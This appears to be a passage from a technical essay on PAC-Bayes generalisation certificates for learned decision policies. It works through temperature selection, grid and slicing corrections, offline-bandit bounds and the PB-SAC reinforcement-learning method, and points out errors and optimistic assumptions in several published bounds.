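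The mathematics student's KL is more than 5,000 nats, a thousand times the service's. The student's certificate is still useful because there are 456,285 prompts and B is 1. On the service's log, with 10,000 records and B = 10, the same KL would reduce the basic bound by about 5.

Compression may not have been the most efficient way to certify these students. Each training stage ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, or 12,800 prompts, so most of the data was not used in training. Testing the finished student on 4,096 unused prompts would have required a deduction of only about 0.02. The compression bound is more useful when training has used all the available prompts.

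The guarantee also requires the prior to be independent of the certification prompts. The prior is defined relative to the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, so those prompts must not have been in the model's pretraining data. Some of the general-knowledge questions come from MMLU and ARC, public benchmarks years older than the model, and Zhu and colleagues do not report checking for overlap. If the model had already seen those questions, its accuracy on new ones could be lower than the certificate indicates.

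## Choosing the temperature

The service's certificate of 0.30 depends on λ = 80. With λ = 8 the same log and the same policy would give a vacuous certificate of −0.51. The deduction in the basic bound has two parts, C/λ and λB²/(8n), where C is again KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ). The first falls as λ grows and the second rises, and setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the best value,

λ* = √(8nC) / B.

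For the service λ* is 80, and each part is 0.10.

Using rλ* instead of λ* divides the first part of the deduction by r and multiplies the second by r. At λ*, each part is half of the total, so the change multiplies the total deduction by (r + 1/r)/2. This factor is the same whether the temperature is r times too large or r times too small.

| λ wrong by a factor of | Deduction multiplied by | Service's certificate |
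|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.005 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.6 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 5.05 | −0.51 |

A rough value of λ is therefore good enough if it is the right order of magnitude. Since λ* grows with √n, a value that suits 10,000 records is ten times too small for a million.

### How λ shapes the policy

The calculation above takes Q as given. If the analyst also chooses Q to maximise the certificate, the best choice is the Gibbs posterior, G, and λ decides how far it moves from the prior. Let Z be the average of exp(λV̂(θ)) under P. Writing out KL(Q‖G) and rearranging gives

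V̂(Q) − KL(Q‖P)/λ = ( ln Z − KL(Q‖G) ) / λ.

Z does not depend on Q, so the certificate for any posterior Q other than G is lower than G's by exactly KL(Q‖G)/λ. At λ = 80, an approximation with KL(Q‖G) = 4 nats lowers the certificate by 0.05.

Suppose the estimated values of the rules under P are normally distributed with mean 0.375 and standard deviation 0.0395. Weighting by exp(λV̂) then shifts the distribution up by λ times its variance, and the KL divergence from P is λ²/2 times the variance.

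| λ | KL of the Gibbs posterior | Estimated value | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.216 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.281 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| 160 | 20 | 0.625 | 0.281 |

The third row is the service's policy. The formula for λ* still holds at the best row, but KL now also depends on λ, so the analyst has to solve for λ and KL together.

### Why the best value cannot be plugged in

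λ* depends on the log, because its formula contains KL, which depends on Q, and Q is learned from the log. The proof of the basic bound fixes λ first and then shows that A ≤ 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. A depends on λ, so the guarantee covers only the λ fixed in advance. If an analyst tries seven values of λ at δ = 0.05 and reports the best result, the proof guarantees only that the probability of at least one of the seven bounds failing is no more than 7 × 0.05, or 35 per cent.

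Training software makes it easy to optimise λ along with the other parameters. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) warns against tuning λ by gradient descent on the data used to compute the bound, because λ then becomes a random variable and the theorem assumes a constant. In an exercise on a bound that uses an observed variance, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* points out that the best λ depends on the data. This would be true even if KL were known, because the observed variance also depends on the data.

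A certificate needs no allowance for choosing λ in one useful case, when the prior is discrete and Q puts all its probability on a single rule θ. KL is then ln(1/p(θ)), which is known for every rule before the data arrive, so each rule can have its own best λ. Each rule also gets a failure probability of δp(θ), and these probabilities add up to δ. The compression certificate for the four-billion-parameter language model is an example.

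In other cases the simplest remedy is to guess KL in advance. A rough guess is enough, because λ* grows with the square root of KL + ln(1/δ). If the service had guessed a KL of 0, λ would have been 49 and the deduction 0.22, while a guess of 20 would have given λ = 136 and a deduction of 0.23. The analyst can get a reasonable guess by first trying the whole procedure on the records set aside for building the prior.

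### Searching over a grid

The analyst can choose λ after seeing the data if it comes from a grid of k values fixed beforehand. A union bound over the grid adds ln k to C. For the seven values 10, 20, 40, ..., 640, this adds ln 7, or 1.9 nats, and raises the service's deduction from 0.200 to 0.224. With values spaced by a factor of two, some grid value is within a factor of √2 of the best λ, so the spacing adds at most 6 per cent to the deduction.

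Part of that grid is unnecessary. KL is never negative, so C is at least 3.0 and λ* is at least 49. If λ* were above 400, the deduction would exceed 1 and the certificate would be vacuous for any policy with an estimated value up to 1. The values 80, 160 and 320 cover the useful range and give a deduction of 0.214. Flynn and colleagues suggest choosing the ends of the grid this way, by bounding the data-dependent terms in the formula for the best λ. They add that the same techniques work for the clipping threshold τ. If λ and τ each have a grid, the penalties for the two grids add up.

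The spacing of the candidate temperatures matters more than their number. Alquier compares two grids. The grid 1, 2, 3, …, n adds ln n, or 9.2 nats for the service, while the powers of e between 1 and n add about ln(1 + ln n), or 2.3 nats. The second grid is coarser, but its spacing increases the deduction by at most 13 per cent.

Sakhi and colleagues use 100 evenly spaced values of λ for their Bernstein-type bound. They derive the lower end from the fact that KL cannot be negative, and set the upper end so that the factor g stays below about 1.1. For the service under uniform logging, with c = 1/2, searching over the 100 values reduces the certificate from 0.406 to 0.390, which is below the current policy's 0.40. Six values spaced by a factor of two would cover the same interval, but the certificate would still be just under 0.40, whereas a λ fixed well in advance would have kept it above.

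### Bounds that hold for every λ

The kl bound and Catoni's bound cover every positive λ, but they include a term that grows like half of ln n. The proof for a fixed λ uses an exponential expression whose expectation is at most 1, and exp(n · kl) is the largest value of that expression over all λ. Taking the largest value separately for each logged dataset raises the expectation, which produces the extra term.

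Ishikawa and Tamano calculate by how much. After rescaling to between 0 and 1, the worst case is a series of coin flips, for which the expectation is the sum over k from 0 to n of

(number of ways to get k heads) × (k/n)^k × (1 − k/n)^(n−k).

The coin's bias cancels out of this sum. The two end terms are 1 each, and the others add up to at most about √(1.57n) by Stirling's formula. For 10,000 records, the total is at most about 127 and its logarithm about 4.8 nats, compared with 5.3 nats for the simpler limit 2√n.

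With such a bound, the analyst can tune λ by gradient descent on the certification data. Sakhi and colleagues do this for Catoni's bound, optimising λ together with the mean and width of Q. The warning in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* does not apply here because it concerns bounds for a fixed λ.

### Slicing the possible KL values

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, object to grids because the best λ may not lie in the grid, so a grid does not lead to an exact formula free of λ. They instead divide the possible events into slices and find the best λ for each. For KL, the slices run from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on. Slice k gets the λ that would be best if KL were k, and a failure probability of δ/(1.645k²), so the failure probabilities add up to δ. Once the analyst knows KL, they use the λ for the slice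 it falls in.

For a KL of 5, slicing adds 3.7 nats and gives a deduction of 0.242. For the basic bound, slicing is equivalent to a grid with unequal failure probabilities, since each slice has one λ fixed in advance. Slicing gives a formula, which is useful in a proof. For a certificate, where only the number matters, a short grid is better because it adds fewer nats.

| Choice of λ | Nats added | Service's deduction |
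|---|---|---|
| Best value, known in advance | 0 | 0.200 |
| Fixed, from a guessed KL of 20 | 0 | 0.229 |
| Grid of 3 values | 1.1 | 0.214 |
| Grid of 7 values | 1.9 | 0.224 |
| Slices of KL | 3.7 | 0.242 |
| Powers of e from 1 to n | 2.3 | 0.255 |
| Every λ, using the range only | 5.3 | 0.258 |
| Every whole number from 1 to n | 9.2 | 0.293 |

The row for every λ uses a simplified kl bound that ignores the mean. The choice of remedy matters less with sharper bounds, such as the full kl bound and logarithmic smoothing. Under uniform logging, that choice changed the service's certificate by only about 0.02.

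### Slicing applied to offline bandits

Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, apply slicing to logged decisions. They state their theorems for bandits without contexts, where each action is a rule, but the proof of the first also works for the parameters θ. If ε is the smallest propensity, the first theorem limits the error of the estimate in both directions to

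(1/ε) √( ( KL + ln(4.19/δ) ) / n ).

For the service, this limit is 0.307, so the certificate is 0.19. If the best λ were known in advance, the limit would be 0.208. Gouverneur and colleagues call their bounds almost optimal because, as n grows, they shrink at the same rate as the bound with the best λ, but their constant is up to about one and a half times as large. Much of the increase comes from replacing a logarithm of KL with KL itself to simplify the formula.

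The proof contains a harmless error. The failure probabilities printed for the slices are missing a factor of pi, so they add up to 3.14δ instead of δ, but the slack in the last step more than makes up for this. With the correct probabilities, the same argument gives a limit of 0.279 for the service, which is better than the theorem's.

The second theorem, based on Bernstein's inequality, has more serious problems. It promises a limit of

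2 √( (e − 2)( KL + ln(4.19/δ) ) / (nε) )

for every policy whose KL is at most

( 2(e − 2) − nε( 2 + ln(2/δ) ) ) / (2nε).

For the service, nε is 1,000 and this ceiling on KL is −2.8. KL is never negative, so no policy satisfies the condition. At δ = 0.05, the ceiling is positive only if nε is below about 0.25. With a propensity of 0.1, that limits the log to at most two records.

The problem comes from restricting λ to values below 1. The service needs a λ of about 93, and Bernstein's inequality, as Gouverneur and colleagues state it, allows λ up to nε, which is 1,000 here. With the correct limit, the condition becomes roughly KL ≤ 1.4nε, which the service's policy easily meets.

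The constant in front of the square root also looks wrong. For the service, the printed limit is 0.165, but the paper's formula for the limit when the best λ is known gives 0.223. The slicing argument starts from the same inequality and loosens it because the best λ is unknown, so it cannot produce a smaller limit. Following the proof through gives a constant of 4 instead of 2, and a limit of 0.33. An auditor should not accept a certificate that relies on the second theorem as printed.

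### PROWL and its two temperatures

Ishikawa and Tamano's method, PROWL, is the most fully worked-out example of choosing a temperature from the data. It learns treatment rules from rewards that it first lowers to allow for uncertainty about them. With K = 2/ε − 1 for the width of its doubly robust scores, L̂(Q) = (1/ε − V̂(Q))/K is a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q and all γ > 0,

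V(Q) ≥ 1/ε − K · [ 1 − exp( −γL̂(Q) − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ/δ) )/n ) ] / ( 1 − e^(−γ) ),

where ξ is the limit on the coin-flip sum, 127 for 10,000 records. This is Catoni's bound, and γ is a temperature per record. For a fixed γ, the best Q is again a Gibbs posterior.

The method uses one temperature, η, to shape the posterior and another, γ, to evaluate the bound, whereas the basic bound uses a single λ for both. In the experiments, η and γ each range over 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. PROWL builds a posterior for each η, evaluates it with each γ and keeps the pair with the highest bound among the 49. Searching over η doesn't loosen the bound, because any PAC-Bayes bound already holds for every Q at once. Only the search over γ requires a guarantee that is uniform over temperatures, which ξ provides.

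Using different values of λ to shape the posterior and to evaluate the bound can also improve the certificate. In the normal-curve example, the posterior shaped with λ = 160 has a KL of 20. Evaluating the bound with the same λ gives a certificate of 0.281, while the best value for that KL, λ = 136, gives 0.286.

PROWL's bound includes a penalty, ln ξ, for covering more temperatures than the method uses. PROWL evaluates only seven values of γ, and a union bound over them would have a penalty of ln 7, which is less than ln ξ for any sample of more than about 16 records. For the service, with doubly robust scores and K = 19, PROWL's bound as stated gives at most 0.02, while the basic bound with a well-placed grid of seven values gives about 0.07.

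The grid would also need to change with the sample size. When L̂ is near 1/2, the best γ is about √(8(KL + ln(ξ/δ))/n). This is around 0.6 for the 200 records in many of the simulations, which is well inside the grid. For the service it is 0.10, just below the grid's smallest value of 1/8, and for a million records it is 0.011. With a million records, a γ of 1/8 would give a deduction of 0.30, while the best γ would give 0.05.

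Ishikawa and Tamano use the bound as a tuning score in their experiments, and it does not certify the resulting policies. They fit the reward models to the whole learning sample by ridge regression. They also search a finite library of candidate rules, some of them fitted to that sample, so a prior over the library depends on the data. They report no values of the bound. The values they call certified in the hospital trial are estimates on held-out patients, using the lowered reward. PROWL scored 0.904, never sending an alert scored 0.905, and the other learned rules scored between 0.900 and 0.904.

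Differences of that size are far too small to detect with the bound. With 4,000 patients, a KL of 5 and the paper's δ of 0.1, the deduction would be about 0.11. None of the comparisons varies only the way the temperature is chosen, so they don't show whether choosing it by the bound leads to better rules.

### The best certificate and the best policy

The λ with the highest certificate may not give the policy with the highest value. Suppose the estimates in the normal-curve example contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is about right for 10,000 records under uniform logging. About three quarters of the variance between rules is then real, so on average about three quarters of any gain in estimated value is real too. The last column gives the certificate from the observed-second-moment bound with t = 0.02.

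| λ shaping the posterior | True value | Basic certificate | Second-moment certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.47 | 0.300 | 0.410 |
| 160 | 0.56 | 0.281 | 0.448 |

The basic bound favours λ = 80 because it allows for the largest noise the range permits. The second-moment bound measures the noise more accurately and favours the better policy. An analyst who tunes with a loose bound therefore tends to deploy a policy that stays too close to the prior. Sakhi and colleagues found that tighter bounds produced better policies, but they compared different bounds, so their result does not show that the best λ within one bound gives the best policy.

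A common alternative is to train a policy for each λ on part of the log and pick the one with the highest estimated value on the rest. Sakhi and colleagues object that this selection relies on the same high-variance estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against. It also requires training several policies, each on only part of the data.

*Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (Saito and Nomura, 2024) shows experimentally that the first objection is serious. Tuning on an unbiased estimate can select settings whose performance the estimate greatly overstates. The paper also proposes corrections to the usual procedure. For example, suppose a small λ gives a policy that copies the logging policy and has a value of 0.45, while a large λ gives a rule that always takes actions with propensity 0.1 and has a value of 0.40. On 2,000 held-out records, the standard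 errors of the two estimates are 0.011 and 0.044. Tuning selects the worse policy about one time in eight, and in those cases its estimate averages 0.47.

Held-out records can still support a certificate if the analyst applies a lower bound to each candidate instead of comparing estimates. With seven candidates and half of the log held out, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give a deduction of 0.222, with no KL term. Certifying on the whole log with a grid of seven gives a deduction of 0.224. The two deductions are equal when KL is ln(7/δ), which is 4.9 nats. When KL is larger, the held-out half gives a higher certificate to a policy with the same estimated value. But that policy has learned from only 5,000 records, so its value may well be lower.

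## Certifying policies that act over many steps

A policy that makes many decisions in a row, such as a robot's controller, affects the situations it faces next. In reinforcement learning, each situation is called a state, and a complete run of decisions is called an episode. The policy's value V becomes its expected return, where the return is the total reward over an episode. Researchers usually discount the return by multiplying each reward by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start and the discount factor γ is a little below 1.

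The basic bound still works if each data point is a whole episode, because episodes that start separately are independent. But n is now the number of episodes, so 100 episodes of 500 steps are only 100 data points, although they contain 50,000 decisions. B also grows, because with rewards between 0 and 1, the return over H steps can be as high as (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), which is 99.3 for 500 steps and γ = 0.99.

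### Weights that multiply

To value a new policy from another policy's episodes, the analyst needs the probability of the whole episode under each policy. Both policies face the same environment, so its transition probabilities cancel, leaving

w = product over the steps t of π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ).

Suppose the logging policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.55. The ratio at each step is 1.1 or 0.9. Over 500 steps, these ratios can multiply to a weight as large as 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. The weights average 1, but the median weight is about 0.08 and the mean square is 145. A hundred logged episodes therefore provide no more information about the new policy's value than one episode run under that policy.

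The problem appears much sooner with ten actions. Suppose each of the service's 10,000 records is a short episode in which the logging policy chose uniformly at random among ten actions at each step, and the reward is the average over the episode's decisions. Suppose also that the new policy earns a reward on half of its decisions, and that KL and δ are the same as before.

| Decisions per episode | Largest weight | Basic certificate | Second-moment certificate |
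|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 100 | −1.50 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1,000 | −19.5 | −0.23 |

By the third decision, even the sharper bound is vacuous. Overlap is also harder to achieve, since the log must cover both the new policy's actions and the states it would reach. Steier uses a concentrability coefficient to measure how well the data cover those states. If the coefficient is infinite, no amount of data makes consistent improvement possible without further assumptions.

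### Certifying a value function step by step

The earliest PAC-Bayes work on reinforcement learning avoided whole-episode weights by using single steps as data. A value function v(x) gives the expected return from state x, and it satisfies the Bellman equation,

v(x) = E[ r + γ v(x′) ],

where r is the next reward and x′ the next state. Given an approximation u, an analyst can check this equation on recorded steps. The gap between u(x) and the expectation of r + γu(x′) is the Bellman error. An error of e at every step can add up to e + γe + γ²e + …, or e/(1 − γ), over a whole return.

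Milani Fard and Pineau, in *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds for policies that act over many steps, in problems with finitely many states. One bound puts the prior on value functions and another on models of the environment. They tested the second on a chain of ten states with γ = 0.9. With 20 samples of every action in every state, δ = 0.05 and a KL of zero, the constant their theorem guarantees gives a deduction of about 114, though no value in this problem can exceed 10. Their experiments used a more optimistic constant, so the bound served as a score for choosing how far to trust the prior, not as a guarantee.

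The scores were useful for that purpose. In a grid world with puddles, scoring with the value-function bound gave a regret (lost value) of 0.12 when the prior was helpful, compared with 0.10 for ordinary Bayesian inference. When the prior was misleading, the regret was 0.22, compared with 1.16 for Bayesian inference.

Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári extended the approach to continuous states in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem bounds the squared error of u, averaged over the states that the policy visits, by

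( observed squared Bellman error + sampling allowance − variance term ) / (1 − γ)².

The variance term is needed because a random next state makes r + γu(x′) differ from u(x) even when u is exact. This variance is unknown in general, and the bound assumes that the analyst knows it or can estimate it from separate data, for example by resetting to the same state and sampling the next one twice. To allow for dependence between steps, the bound divides the number of steps by a forgetting time, which is 1 for independent data and larger when later steps depend on earlier ones.

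Long horizons make this bound vacuous because the factor 1/(1 − γ)² enters it twice. The squared Bellman error of one step can be as large as 1/(1 − γ)², and the theorem multiplies the allowance for that error by the same factor. The table shows the effect for rewards between 0 and 1, using the basic bound's allowance for 10,000 independent steps and the service's KL and δ.

| γ | Allowance for the squared Bellman error | Resulting error in value | Largest possible value |
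|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 1,400 | 100 |

Zitouni and colleagues also say that the earlier bounds grow as (1 − γ)⁻⁴. Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári used discounts of 0.9 and 0.8 in their experiments, with very short trajectories of five steps in a simulated car problem and one step in a model of epileptic seizures. The bound was again useful for deciding how much weight to give a prior. In the car problem, using the bound this way reduced the error from 2.35 without the prior to 1.03 when the prior came from a similar task, and it gave little weight to a prior from a task with different rewards.

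Later work also used these bounds for training. For example, *PAC-Bayesian Soft Actor-Critic Learning* (2023) uses a PAC-Bayes bound as the training objective for the critic, the network that predicts returns.

### One environment as one data point

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) avoids both the Bellman error and the weights. Its goal is for a robot to succeed in environments it has never seen, so it treats each training environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object to grasp, as one data point. A policy's cost in an environment is a single number between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Only this number enters the bound, so the steps of a run can depend on each other in any way. B is 1 however long the run lasts, and the kl bound applies without change.

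For this approach, the analyst must be able to run any candidate policy in every training environment, normally in a simulator. The analyst tries each policy directly, so importance weights are unnecessary.

In the first test, a simulated ground vehicle with a depth sensor drove for 100 steps among 20 to 40 cylinders. The prior was uniform over 50 candidate policies, so the KL divergence could not exceed ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. With δ = 0.01, the bound guaranteed the following rates of collision-free runs. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the true rates from another 100,000 environments.

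| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Estimated true success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

When a continuous family of ten-parameter policies replaced the 50 candidates, 100 environments gave a slightly better policy (92.5 per cent) but a weaker guarantee (77.6 per cent).

They also trained a neural network to choose grasps for a robot arm, using 2,000 simulated objects. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6 per cent, and the policy succeeded on 82.0 per cent of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the KL penalty succeeded on 78.0 per cent. Part of the gap between guarantee and performance came from estimating the average over Q with only 1,000 sampled policies. If the training cost was near 0.18, the allowance for that sampling was about 0.05.

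The hardware test used a small drone that had to fly past obstacles for five seconds and land. With 1,000 simulated environments, the guaranteed success rate was 88.6 per cent, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. Twenty flights are too few to test the figure closely, since 18 successes are compatible with a true rate from 68 to 99 per cent. The guarantee also covers only the simulated environments and does not account for differences between the simulator and the real drone.

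Majumdar and colleagues also extended the bound to new environments from a different distribution, provided that its KL divergence from the training distribution is below a known limit. They tested this with a limit of 0.0819 nats and obstacles that tended to be larger than those in training. With 5,000 environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 per cent and the true rate was about 91.8 per cent. In practice, the limit is hard to justify because the new distribution is usually unknown.

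The same idea also applies across tasks. In *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2025) treat an agent's life as a stream of tasks drawn from a distribution and learn a single distribution over policies for all of them.

### The mixing-time bound in PB-SAC

PB-SAC, which Zitouni and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is an attempt to get more from each episode than one data point. Their bound relies on the fact that changing a single step usually changes the return only a little. If a different reward occurs at step h of one of T episodes, the average discounted return changes by at most

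cₕ = γʰ⁻¹ R_max / T,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. For independent data, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the error of an average by the square root of the sum of the squared cₕ. A result by Paulin extends the inequality to Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends on the past only through the present one. The extension multiplies the sum of squares by a mixing constant, written κ here. After the change of measure, the certificate is

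V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − R_max √( κ (1 − γ²ᴴ) ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ) ) / ( T (1 − γ²) ) ).

The possible gain comes from adding the squares of the discounts instead of the discounts themselves. With γ = 0.99, the discounts over 500 steps add up to 99.3, but the square root of the sum of their squares is only 7.1. If the steps were nearly independent, good and bad luck at different steps would largely cancel.

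The mixing constant measures how far they are from independent. Let t(ε) be the number of steps after which the chain's distribution hardly depends on where it started, in the sense that any two starting states lead to distributions within ε of each other in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Then

κ = the smallest value, over ε between 0 and 1, of t(ε) · ( (2 − ε)/(1 − ε) )².

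Each certificate in PB-SAC uses 100 episodes of 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. The table adds the assumptions that the KL is 5 and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible discounted return is 99.3.

| Treatment of the data | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Mixing bound, κ = 4 | 3.9 |
| Mixing bound, κ = 100 | 20 |
| Mixing bound, κ = 1,000 | 62 |
| Each on-policy episode as one independent return | 19 |

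The last row is the basic bound with B = 99.3 and a temperature fixed in advance near its best value. It needs no mixing time, and it is tighter than the mixing bound whenever κ is above about 94. The squared factor in the definition of κ is at least 4, so κ can be below about 94 only if much of the influence of the robot's current state fades within 23 steps.

The mixing bound could be a little tighter. Zitouni and colleagues set a free constant in the proof to 1/2 for simplicity, and setting it to 0.9 would lower the deduction in the first row from 3.9 to 3.1.

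The assumed KL of 5 is optimistic for such a network. Its two hidden layers have 256 units each, so 65,536 weights connect those layers alone. If Q and P have the same standard deviation in each of these weights and their means differ by a tenth of it, the KL is 328 nats and the deduction at κ = 4 rises to 26.

### How PB-SAC trains a policy

PB-SAC adds the bound to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard actor-critic method with a randomised policy. Q is a Gaussian over the policy network's parameters. For most of training, SAC updates the network as usual and the mean of Q follows its parameters. To explore, the method sometimes draws several policies from Q and takes whichever of their actions has the highest predicted return.

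Every 20,000 steps, it collects fresh episodes with the current policy, estimates the mixing time from them and splits them into a training part and a test part. It improves Q on the training part and calculates the bound on the test part. The square root makes the bound awkward to optimise directly, so the method uses the identity

√x = the smallest value, over λ > 0, of x/(2λ) + λ/2.

It alternates between updating Q with λ fixed and setting λ to √x with Q fixed. To update Q, it samples policies, reweights the same episodes to estimate each policy's return, and shifts the Gaussian towards the policies with higher estimates. The reported certificate uses the square-root form, so tuning λ this way does not affect its validity.

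A jump in Q can leave the critics badly matched to the new policy. After each update, the method therefore freezes the policy for a while and trains the critics on 256 policies drawn from Q.

The method also updates the prior at intervals, replacing its centre and width with a weighted average of the prior's and Q's. Q has a weight of 0.99 at first and less later. Without these updates, KL grew so large that it pulled the policy back towards its starting point. Moving the prior is legitimate because the next certificate uses episodes collected after the move.

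The split makes even this prior unnecessary for the final certificate. The method fixes Q before using the test part, so the analyst can use Q itself as the prior, which makes the KL zero. With an equal split, this would lower the deduction at κ = 4 from 5.5 to 3.3.

Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC on HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, four of the MuJoCo robots that Tasdighi and colleagues used. It performed about as well as SAC on all four. On a version of Ant with rare, delayed rewards, it outperformed both SAC and PBAC, an earlier PAC-Bayes exploration method, by the end of training. The certified return rose with the estimated return during training, and on HalfCheetah the certificates became informative within 100,000 steps.

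These graphs compare the certificate with the estimate used to calculate it, so they would not show whether that estimate was too high. Running policies drawn from Q on a separate set of episodes could show this. The certificate also applies to discounted return. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry almost two thirds of the total weight, so a robot that ran well for 100 steps and then fell could still have a good certificate.

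### Per-step constants and importance weights

The constants cₕ are correct when the policy being certified also collected the episodes. But PB-SAC evaluates policies drawn from Q on episodes collected by the current policy, so it weights each return. Changing the action at one step changes a factor of that weight, which rescales the rewards from the whole episode.

Suppose an episode has a return of 99.3 and a weight of 1. If its last action were replaced by one that has probability zero under the new policy, the weight would drop to 0 and the weighted return would fall by 99.3. The constant for the last step allows a change of only γ⁴⁹⁹, or 0.0066, which is about 15,000 times too small.

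Zitouni and colleagues justify the constants by assuming that weighted rewards stay between 0 and R_max, for instance because of clipping, and then treating them like on-policy rewards. But the constants have to limit how much one step can change the result, and a limit on the result's size does not do that. Limiting the weight does not help in the example, where it already never exceeds 1.

A more generous reading of the assumption would give each reward its own weight, which depends only on the actions up to that point. A change at step h would then affect all rewards from step h onwards. With the constants adjusted for this, the deduction at κ = 4 is about 390, nearly four times the largest possible return. If a single weight between 0 and 1 applies to the whole return, the deduction is over 1,200. In that case, treating each weighted episode as one data point is much better, because its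 range is still 99.3 and the deduction is still 19.

### Self-normalised weights

Zitouni and colleagues repeat the argument that, when returns are non-negative, clipping the episode weights only makes a certificate more cautious. But their implementation instead takes the logarithms of the weights, standardises them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the results and divides them by their sum. They argue that this keeps every weight between 0 and 1 and so "enjoys the same conservative property".

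Applying a softmax to standardised log importance weights can give the wrong value for a policy. Suppose an episode has one decision, in which a good action earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. The logging policy takes the good action with probability 0.9 and the new policy takes it with probability 0.1, so the new policy's value is 0.10. In a log of 100 episodes with 90 good actions, the true weights are 1/9 for the good action and 9 for the bad one. Their logarithms, once standardised, are −1/3 and 3. The softmax then gives the good actions 24 per cent of the total weight, so the estimate is 0.24 instead of 0.10.

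This calculation takes a weighted average using the softmax weights, which add up to 1. Putting those weights directly into the paper's formula, which also divides by the number of episodes, would make the estimate far too small to be useful.

Standardising causes the error here, since ordinary self-normalised weights would give 0.10 for this log. It also hides how different the policies are. When the logarithms of the weights roughly follow a normal curve, 100 episodes with standardised weights are about as informative as 37 equally weighted episodes, whether the true weights differ by a factor of two or by a factor of 10²⁰. When the true weights vary widely, standardising moves the estimate towards the average return of the policy that collected the data.

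### Negative rewards

The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and R_max. The standard HalfCheetah reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions, so a robot that slides backwards gets a negative reward. The other three tasks add a bonus for staying upright, which makes negative rewards rarer but still possible.

Negative returns are a minor problem for on-policy episodes, because the width of the reward range can replace R_max. They are a more serious problem when importance weights are clipped. An episode with a return of −10 and a weight of 3 should contribute −30, but clipping the weight to 1 changes the contribution to −10 and raises the estimate.

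An analyst can add a constant to every reward before weighting and subtract its discounted total afterwards. In the three tasks where an episode ends if the robot falls, the analyst must also count the constant for the steps missing after the fall, or the correction will be wrong.

R_max also determines the size of the deduction. A well-trained half-cheetah earns roughly 10 per step, so an R_max of 1 would be much too low. The paper's hyperparameter table does not list R_max. At R_max = 10, the deduction for κ = 4 is 39 and the largest possible return is 993.

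### How small the mixing constant can be

Zitouni and colleagues tested fixed values of the mixing constant κ from 1 to 1,000 on HalfCheetah. Their definition rules out κ = 1, because the number of steps t(ε) is at least 1 and the squared factor is at least 4. κ is therefore at least 4 even if every step is independent of the last. They explain in a footnote that κ = 1 corresponds to McDiarmid's original inequality for independent data, and that they include it to show how tight such bounds can be. That inequality is correct for independent steps, but a robot's steps are not independent. At κ = 1 the deduction would be 2.0, half the smallest deduction the definition allows.

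They found that certificates remained meaningful even at 1,000. For rewards between 0 and R_max and a KL of 5, the deduction is 62 R_max, so the certificate is positive only if the estimated return is above 62 per cent of the maximum. With a KL of zero, the threshold is still 37 per cent.

In ordinary training, PB-SAC estimates the mixing time from how quickly the correlation between rewards at different steps fades. The authors warn that too low an estimate makes the certificate overconfident, so they compare estimates from rewards and state features and keep the highest value seen so far.

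These precautions help, but correlation can miss the dependence that matters. Suppose a coin flip at the start of an episode decides which of two doors a robot goes through, and the choice affects only the last reward. The earlier rewards would show no correlation, although the robot's state would depend on the flip throughout the episode. The definition also compares the worst pair of starting states, and a half-cheetah that has landed on its back may stay there for the rest of the episode.

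κ has an upper bound that requires no estimation. Separate episodes are independent, so dependence between steps lasts at most H steps, and κ is at most 4H. For episodes of 500 steps, this bound is 2,000, which gives a deduction of 88, compared with 19 from the simpler bound for independent episodes.

### Repeated certificates during training

A run of one million steps with an update every 20,000 steps produces 50 certificates. Each has a failure probability of 0.1, so up to five could be wrong on average. Zitouni and colleagues do not state a correction for this. An analyst who picks the training stage with the highest certificate needs one, but an analyst who decides in advance to use only the last certificate does not, because that certificate rests on fresh episodes.

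The correction is cheap. Giving each certificate a failure probability of 0.1/50 raises the deduction at κ = 4 from 3.9 to 4.8.

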